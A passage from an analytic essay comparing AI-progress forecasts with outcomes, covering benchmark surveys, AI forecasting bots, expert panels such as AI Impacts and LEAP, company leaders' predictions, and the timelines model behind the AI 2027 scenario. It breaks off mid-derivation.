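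Reasoning about trends probably explains more of the accuracy on RE-Bench. Respondents whose forecasts were between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on past rates of improvement, although they disagreed about what those rates were. Those with higher forecasts expected developers to optimize heavily for tasks of this kind, on which models get quick feedback. Some forecast scores above 1.82, which the survey's background information implied was the highest possible average. Many respondents with the lowest forecasts gave no real argument for them. The median did not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts were.

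Forecasters gave good reasons to expect fast progress on SWE-bench Verified. Reasoning models suited the tasks, developers competed for high scores, and benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and is puzzled that the score did not get closer to 90%.

The starting score may explain part of the puzzle, because some forecasters began from o3's 71.7%, the five-attempt score that the survey did not count. A forecaster who predicted a rise from 71.7% to 88% expected an increase of 1.06 in log-odds. The best single-attempt score rose from 62% in December 2024 to 80.9%, an increase of 0.95. That forecaster was therefore nearly right about the pace of progress and wrong mainly about the starting score.

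An outdated starting score also contributed to the large miss on Cybench. The respondents started from 35%, but the true score was 45%. If they had expected the same rise in log-odds from 45%, they would have predicted 71%, and the error would have been almost half as large. In their written explanations, some said that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny.

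Forecasters did worst on revenue. They expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annualized from their latest monthly figures, to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was again out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue only to double or triple in 2025, when it actually grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

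Respondents underestimated what customers would pay for AI but greatly overestimated public concern about it. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. They forecast benchmark scores well but were less accurate about AI's effects.

Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome, compared with 58% for revenue. The benchmark figures are limited evidence of good calibration because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. If Cybench had reached 95%, for example, most people's intervals for it would have been wrong. The figures suggest that people's ranges were wide enough for the surprises of 2025, but they don't show whether the ranges would be wide enough in a typical year.

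AI Futures Project notes that respondents were about right on benchmarks and gave a median date of 2030 for machines that surpass people at every cognitive task, which, taken naively, suggests that the world is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected such machines later predicted the benchmarks slightly better than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. One possible reason is that people can expect the same scores and disagree about how much real work those scores represent. As in the 2022 tournament, neither side of the long-run dispute was clearly more accurate in the short run.

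### Early results for 2026

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026. It closed on 25 January and cannot be fully scored until the year ends. The Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copied its question about FrontierMath's hardest problems from the survey. At one point, traders gave a score of 80% or more by the end of the year about a 13% chance. Traders can revise their bets every day, but survey respondents could not change their answers after January.

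Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten predictions in January 2026 about tasks that AI might do by December. Five tasks were given a probability of about 80%, and five harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives Cotra's own scoring in mid-August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks by finishing a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old could and solving the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a simple visual novel of the required quality.

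The other cases show how hard such questions are to settle. Two AI models that helped with the scoring gave different answers on whether an agent had organized a child's birthday party, so Cotra recorded that task as unclear. One of the harder tasks was to write a paper fit for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. AI agents had proved new results, but several people who replied to Cotra online doubted that the agents could explain their research well enough to write such a paper. Cotra judged that AI had met the prediction in spirit. AI was still far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests.

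Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The stated probabilities still look reasonable, because a well-calibrated forecaster would expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. Cotra also cautioned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI, so quick progress on them may overstate AI's general progress.

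### Why forecasters did better in 2025 than in 2022

The most obvious explanation is the shorter horizon. The AI Digest survey asked about the next twelve months, while the 2022 tournament asked about results two to three years away, and longer forecasts accumulate more error even if the forecasters are equally skilled. But a short horizon does not help much if a new method arrives within it. Steinhardt's first forecasts also covered less than a year, and the one for MATH was the worst of all.

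The difference between the crowds probably mattered more. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined an expert panel and predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most other panelists' forecasts were lower. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's respondents came much closer, despite having less information. They had already predicted 40% for the end of 2025, and the best score at that date was 40%.

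People who follow AI closely and expect rapid change will forecast well in years of rapid change. Their success could reflect real knowledge, a general optimism about technology, or both. Their errors on SWE-bench Verified and public opinion suggest that some of their success came from optimism. In a year when progress stalled, they might have done worse than the superforecasters.

Visible progress also helped forecasters. Respondents who answered before o3 was announced had a median error of about 30 points on FrontierMath, while those who answered afterward had a median error of about 10. Both groups came from much the same crowd and had almost the same time horizon. This is the best evidence that seeing a new method at work improves forecasts, although the two groups were not identical. Hypermind's forecasters had no comparable warning in 2021, because MATH was new, few teams had tried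 to improve scores on it, and Minerva was released after the forecasts were made.

Todd also points to how people used the data. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low scores climb when progress is steady in log-odds. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes and was making more accurate forecasts.

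Luck also affected the results. The apparently perfect FrontierMath forecast depended on when the survey happened to be open, and the RE-Bench outcome depended on which models METR happened to test. Because benchmark scores rise together, the five results provide only as much evidence as one or two independent tests. The survey therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that an informed crowd can predict benchmark scores a year ahead when the main new method is already visible.

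### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in forecasting contests, and most do more than ask a language model for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system by the company Cassi AI that breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves recent information and discards what is irrelevant or outdated. Several language models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

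ForecastBench is the institute's benchmark, and its questions have no known answers when the systems respond. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced it, found that the best models of the time were only about as accurate as the median of people with little or no forecasting experience. By July 2026 the leading systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often require judgment about unusual events.

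But the superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, when they answered different questions from the new systems. The institute compared the two groups using a statistical adjustment, which it warned becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving AI systems and people the same questions at about the same time. Ten professional forecasters have three days for each question and can discuss it with each other. The AI systems, which Metaculus calls bots, answer in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, combines their forecasts and compares them with the professionals' combined forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

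100 × ln(bots' probability for the outcome / professionals' probability for it).

A negative score means the professionals did better. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The intervals come from Metaculus, and the last score comes from Wilson.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
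| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The professionals' lead almost disappeared within a year, and by summer 2026 it was far too small to distinguish from chance, though the best four individual forecasters were still people. These results are more convincing than earlier claims that AI had matched the best forecasters, because those claims mostly came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, describes one backtest with 177 questions. The model had a better Brier score than a human crowd, 0.0934 against 0.0952, but only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999. The result also failed to replicate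 on other questions, and the search tool may have leaked information from after the questions closed.

The improvement came sooner than some had forecast. The review cites a linear trend on ForecastBench that put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central date but well inside the interval. However, the first systems to reach it used elaborate search and several models, and the trend may describe simpler systems.

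Matching human forecasters on general questions does not show that AI systems can forecast AI progress. About half of ForecastBench's questions come from data on armed conflict, economics, share prices and Wikipedia. AI is one of 17 subject categories at Metaculus, and the bots and the professionals both answered only 99 questions in the spring contest. If those questions were spread evenly across the categories, about six would be on AI, far too few to measure skill. Some questions about AI companies also do not concern what AI can do, such as the spring questions on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing and whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

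The spring questions also resolved within months, while forecasts of AI progress often cover a year or more. Metaculus tells its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for a contest in which two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, but on AI benchmarks it would encourage the mistake the superforecasters made in 2022.

A direct test would be to ask AI systems to forecast next year's benchmark scores and compare their forecasts with a trend in log-odds and with a survey such as AI Digest's. Most contests suit this poorly because they use yes-or-no questions, but Metaculus includes numerical ones, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about quantiles to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. The test would have to use future outcomes, since the 2025 scores may be in the training data of a 2026 model.

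## Repeated surveys of experts

Contests can score a forecast only after the outcome is known, which may take decades for human-level AI. Repeated surveys provide evidence sooner because they record how expectations change as new systems appear. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, has the longest such series, with surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

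Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and 2,778 (15%) responded. The central question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimate the probability for each. Both formats give the researchers three points on a curve of rising probability. They fit a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's points, average everyone's curves year by year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

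In surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wait until that year fell from 45 years to 38 between the first two surveys, roughly matching the six years that had passed. It then fell to 24 years within fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

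Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. For 32 narrower tasks in both of the later surveys, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Opinions about what would follow human-level AI hardly changed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of human-level AI arriving.

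### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asked another group of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. The 50% date was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date was about 70 years later than the one for tasks. This gap makes little sense if occupations consist of tasks, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for it. The occupation questions first ask about specific workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may bring obstacles to mind. Some respondents may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines.

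Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks experts for the year by which an event reaches a given probability, or for its probability by a given year. In 2023, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance that machines could do every task within 17 years, while answers to the second implied 34 years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally. The change since 2022 is more reliable than either date because the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same mixture of questions. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined answer of 37 years.

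Analysts also have to decide how to combine the answers. If three researchers give chances of 5%, 20% and 95% for 2050, the mean is 40% but the median is 20%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyzed the 2023 answers and combined the task and occupation questions.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
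| Tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The year 2843 results from a minority of respondents who thought full automation of occupations very unlikely even after centuries. Their low probabilities pull down the mean but not the median. Adamczewski is unsure that the median is the better choice, but argues with more confidence that the results should show how much experts disagree. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Press reports mostly quote 2047, the earliest of the three central dates.

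### The Millennium Prize forecast

AI reached one of the narrower milestones in September 2026, when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems chosen by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. The 2023 survey had asked when AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of these, and the combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, and Todd reports that the median of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

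The researchers' median date of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late, but they could still have given 2026 some chance. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would imply about a 4% chance in the first 21 months. Scoring the forecasts properly would require the researchers' full probability distributions.

The survey results also took a long time to be published. AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed them as coming soon in October 2025, and they appeared only in September 2026, the month of the proof. By then the beliefs they recorded were almost two years old, so citing them as current expert opinion would have been misleading.

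Other forecasters were closer, though they answered different questions. In 2025 the median expert on another panel gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the Navier–Stokes proof resolves the question as yes. Todd gave a 7% chance by an earlier deadline, the end of 2027. The median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but that question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The same proof could therefore resolve one of these questions years before another.

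### A change of mind or a change of people

A survey's average can change because respondents changed their minds or because the survey reached different people. In 2023, researchers who earned their first degrees in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others. If their share of the respondents rose from 30% to 50%, the average date would be about two years earlier even if nobody changed their mind.

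Asking the same people twice separates the two effects. Let M₁ and M₂ be the averages of everyone in the first and second surveys, and S₁ and S₂ the averages of those who answered both. Then

M₂ − M₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + [(M₂ − S₂) − (M₁ − S₁)].

The first bracket is the change of belief among people who answered twice. The rest comes from people who joined or left.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) shows how much results can depend on whether a survey samples new people or recontacts earlier respondents. In 2019 its researchers surveyed a new group and also recontacted people from the 2016 survey. The new group's 50% date was 2060, close to the 2058 that the paper gives for 2016, but the recontacted people had moved from 2062 to 2076. The new group's question may have hidden a similar shift towards later dates, because it set an easier target by asking about machines that could do almost all economically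 relevant tasks rather than every task.

AI Impacts mostly surveys new people each time, and in 2023 it added four venues to the two it had used before. Grace and colleagues checked whether the added venues explained the 13-year shift. Respondents from the two original venues had very similar opinions to everyone else, so the new venues were probably not the cause. The check can't show how many individuals changed their minds, or by how much.

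### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves of a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute built to follow the same people over time. The waves began in June 2025. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 a year for answering monthly surveys, and proper scoring rules determine additional prizes for accuracy.

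Who joins and who leaves can still bias a panel's results. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. When Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight, the main results barely changed. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves.

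For numerical questions, LEAP asks each person for a 25%, 50% and 75% quantile. The answers can then show whether individuals are unsure or simply disagree with each other:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts.

A median forecast alone doesn't show how uncertain each expert is or how much the experts disagree. Suppose one expert expects 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another expects 30% with a standard deviation of 15. The average variance within their forecasts is 125 and the variance between them is 100, so uncertainty accounts for 56% of the total. Across LEAP's questions, uncertainty accounted for 49% and disagreement for 51%.

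LEAP's questions have also had wording problems. One asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the report wrongly presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of panelists to report it if it happens and 5% to report it if it doesn't, should answer 24.5%, not 30%. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

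A summary can also obscure what forecasters meant. In another wave, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, two years before the median expert's date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to the institute's description of them as "bullish". Many of them expected an early date partly because they thought the target was easy. They had explained that the benchmark favored AI, because so many systems attempt it and many of its questions depend on data.

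### What had moved by spring 2026

LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It concerned AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of people who took part in both the original wave and the eighth.

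| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Because the same people answered each survey, the changes reflect shifts in their beliefs. Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, which closed most of the gap between the two groups. The average shift was small, but about a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, 15% up and 11% down. The other 74% stayed within one level of their first answer.

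Despite the title, the wave does not show whether dates for artificial general intelligence moved, because the institute does not compare them with earlier answers. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms the 90th percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do agree by then, the median expert expected it to happen by 2050, but headlines that give 2050 as the experts' median leave out this condition. For someone who gave both answers, the chance by 2050 is 40%, and it reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

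### Forecasts that the frontier overtook

AI passed several of LEAP's forecasts long before their deadlines. The table shows the group medians and Todd's own forecasts as a panelist. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems, and the last row gives the time horizon at 80% reliability.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Todd | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
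| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | – | 50% | 97% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems), 2026 | 14% | Below 23% | Below 23% | 23% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The panel's largest miss was on FrontierMath, where the best score was 19% when the experts answered in summer 2025. Their forecast of 75% by the end of 2030 implied a rise of about 0.5 in log-odds a year, but the actual rate up to September 2026 was over 3.5, at least seven times as fast. About 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, so the result was within the range of their opinions but not near the middle.

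The LiveCodeBench Pro result is less precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, which matched the experts' median forecast for 2030. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. According to a comment on the institute's post, the hard set then had only 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and the experts' forecast of 14% was about two. Either score shows that the forecast was too low, but with so few problems, solving a few more or fewer changes the score a lot.

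The time-horizon forecasts show people's reasoning more clearly. The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. If it doubled every seven months, METR's original long-run rate, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. Doubling every four months would give 6.3 hours, close to Todd's forecast. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, so most of the growth that the experts expected by December had already happened.

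The panel's longer forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030. If that means mid-2030, the horizon would need to double only about every 34 months after 2026. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a doubling about every 15 months. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no individual held both views. A forecaster who expects growth to slow this much needs a reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and METR's record up to then showed no slowdown.

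### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared these forecasts with outcomes and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Three of the five personal forecasts Todd counted fell within their stated ranges, and the other two were far too low.

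Forecasters did underestimate AI progress on the benchmarks that Todd discusses, but checking forecasts early exaggerates this tendency. A best score never falls, so a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until 2030 ends. Underestimates therefore show up first, even if the full set of forecasts contains just as many overestimates.

Todd also chose which questions to discuss. The first three LEAP waves included 14 questions clearly linked to AI progress, on subjects such as self-driving taxis, drug discovery and electricity use, and most of their forecasts run to 2027 or later. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro cover mathematics and programming, where AI has improved especially fast. Epoch AI judged the AI Digest survey's benchmark forecasts for 2025 mostly right, so forecasters did not always underestimate progress.

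The assumption that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts may also be out of date. They did in 2022, and LEAP's early waves found a smaller difference in the same direction. By spring 2026, however, superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons for that year than experts did, and earlier dates for eight-hour tasks and artificial general intelligence.

### What company leaders predicted

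Murphy and colleagues collected dated statements by company leaders, who generally expected much faster progress than the panel did. The outcomes of most of these statements are not yet known.

| Source and date | Forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | Artificial general intelligence probably during Trump's second term | Open until January 2029 |
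| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI equal to Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | Open until May 2030 |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence in perhaps five to ten years | Open until August 2035 |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website, judges AI forecasts much more harshly than Todd does. By September it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and counted only one as correct, the prediction of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was among the four misses. But the site deliberately picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than average. It also counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss, while Todd gives partial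 credit for being close.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. It is unclear how to apply this to longer forecasts. If the delay is typically up to a year, something leaders expect in two years would take at most three. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it could take six. The choice between these interpretations matters little for forecasts of next year's models but a lot for forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

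AI company leaders see unreleased models, so they have better information than outsiders. They also gain from investors' enthusiasm, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to work at such companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The survey can't show how much of this gap comes from knowledge and how much from self-selection. Scoring both groups on short-term questions that inside information does not answer would help separate the two.

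### Jobs and economic growth

Forecasters underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks, but not its effects on the whole economy. Todd notes that most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Their forecasts of everyday use were also much closer than those for benchmarks. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

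Revenue was again an exception. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may turn out too high. OpenAI and Anthropic can grow very quickly while remaining a small part of the economy, so forecasters can be badly wrong about revenue and still predict national output accurately.

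The outcomes of longer-term forecasts about jobs are not yet known. The median LEAP expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Murphy and colleagues did not ask how much of that slowdown AI would cause. Sacher and colleagues found that expectations about AI's ability explain part of the disagreement about jobs. Over half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they now do in their jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

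### How far to revise a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging revisions:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that time horizons double every four months and a 70% chance that they double every seven months. A new model then has a time horizon that is three times as likely under the faster trend as under the slower one. This raises the odds of the faster trend from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 56%.

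The forecaster also thinks AI has a 50% chance of automating most research by 2030 if the faster trend holds, and a 10% chance if the slower one does. After the first benchmark score, the overall chance rises from 22% to about 33%. It changes less than the belief about the trend because the outcome would be uncertain even if the trend were known. A forecaster who stayed at 22% would be updating too slowly. If the same model then does well on a similar benchmark, treating that score as equally strong new evidence would raise the forecast to 42%. This would be an overreaction, because the second score was to be expected after the first and should hardly change the forecast.

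Forecasters who expect to give a probability of 40% next month should give 40% today, so the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Frequent revisions in one direction, over many separate questions, suggest that forecasters are updating too slowly, while frequent reversals suggest overreaction. The total amount of movement can also be checked. If a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squared revisions up to resolution should add up to p(1 − p) on average, because unpredictable revisions are uncorrelated and their variances add up to that of the outcome. For a start at 20%, the average is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50% and back twice has already reached 0.36. That could be bad luck on one question, but a high average over many questions would not be.

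By this standard, LEAP's panel seems to have updated its benchmark forecasts too slowly. Its forecasts were too low for mathematics in summer 2025 and for programming that winter, and in spring 2026 it forecast that time horizons would grow at a pace METR had already found too slow for recent models. The small change in the panel's view of AI's impact by 2040 is easier to defend, since someone who expects regulation and slow adoption to limit AI's effects has little reason to change that view because of benchmark results.

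The 13-year shift in the AI Impacts survey is harder to judge. Forecasts barely changed for six years and then jumped, which could mean that researchers had ignored earlier progress, that ChatGPT was truly surprising, or that they overreacted to its fame. Forecasts for near-term milestones moved by only a year, which gives some support to the last explanation. The Navier–Stokes proof is evidence against it, since even the 2023 respondents expected progress on that question far too late.

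Forecasters can make such judgments easier by writing down in advance what they expect to see. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, did this for Anthropic's prediction, which it gave about a 6% chance of coming true. If the prediction was right, by September 2026 AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks inside Anthropic that take people many months. METR's trend implied a time horizon of only 16 hours on METR's own tasks by the end of 2026, and the post assumed horizons on Anthropic's tasks would be half as long.

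METR's November figure of about 40 working hours corresponds to roughly 20 hours on company tasks. That is more than twice what the trend implied, but far short of many months. A reader who started halfway between the two views should therefore expect faster progress than the old trend implied and consider Anthropic's date less likely than before.

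## AI 2027 and the model behind it

Trends, contests and surveys are of limited help in forecasting an unprecedented event. If AI takes over the research that improves AI, progress could become much faster, and no past case shows by how much. Some forecasters therefore model the causes of progress, such as computing power and research staff. They estimate how each will change and calculate the effect on progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defends this approach because it sets out assumptions that others can inspect and change, but warns that data support only some of the model's values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

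### Forecasts anchored to the brain

The earliest causal forecasts compared computers with the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the two in operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain, rather than to run one. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years (roughly a billion seconds). Cotra estimated that evolution took about 10⁴¹ operations to produce the brain. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, going from the lower anchor to the higher one would take about 26 years. Cotra gave weight to several anchors and projected when a developer could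 afford each, allowing for bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. The median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

To count better algorithms, Cotra converted them into extra compute. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

In 2023 Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimated the compute requirement from the power law for training loss, L(C) = aC^b + c, instead of from the brain. The excess loss, L − c, is also the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell human writing from the model's. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs about log(100)/(L − c) tokens, which is 92 tokens for an excess of 0.05 and about 4,600 for an excess of 0.001. The forecaster chooses how long a text the model should be able to pass off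 as human, such as a scientific paper, and the power law gives the compute required. If b is −0.15, cutting the excess tenfold takes almost five million times as much compute. An AI could do useful research long before it passed such a test, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on compute have a surprisingly good record. That is generous, because human-level AI has not arrived, Moravec's first date has passed, and people remember Kurzweil and Legg partly because their dates now look plausible. The method is also sensitive to its inputs. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which combined a compute requirement based on the brain with the automation of research, originally gave a date of 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

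### The scenario

In April 2025, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, with two alternative endings. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the plot. AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. The US government recognizes the significance of this progress in early 2027 and starts bringing AI companies under its influence.

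A scenario this detailed will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance, all ten come true only 11% of the time. Lifland, who helped write the scenario, recalled in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) giving one detail about the AIs' goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Lifland's median date for the "superhuman coder", the milestone that sets off the rapid part of the scenario, was also later than 2027. The model's median with Lifland's settings was December 2028, and Lifland's own was 2030.

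### How the timelines model reached its dates

A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work a company's whole coding staff would do if every coder were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The project used two methods to predict when such an AI would arrive, and the simpler one has four steps.

1. Take the latest 80% time horizon from METR and its doubling time.
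2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need.
3. Calculate how long the horizon takes to get there, assuming either that every doubling takes equally long or that each is shorter than the last.
4. Bring the date forward to allow for the help AI gives to AI research along the way.

The project ran the model many times, with input values drawn at random from ranges judged plausible. With every input at its median, the model's date for the superhuman coder was September 2028 if every doubling took the same time, and January 2027 if each doubling took less time than the one before.

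A critic who writes as titotal published a long analysis in mid-2025 that concentrated on the third step. In the accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months, infinitely many take

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + ... = d / (1 − 0.9) = 10d.

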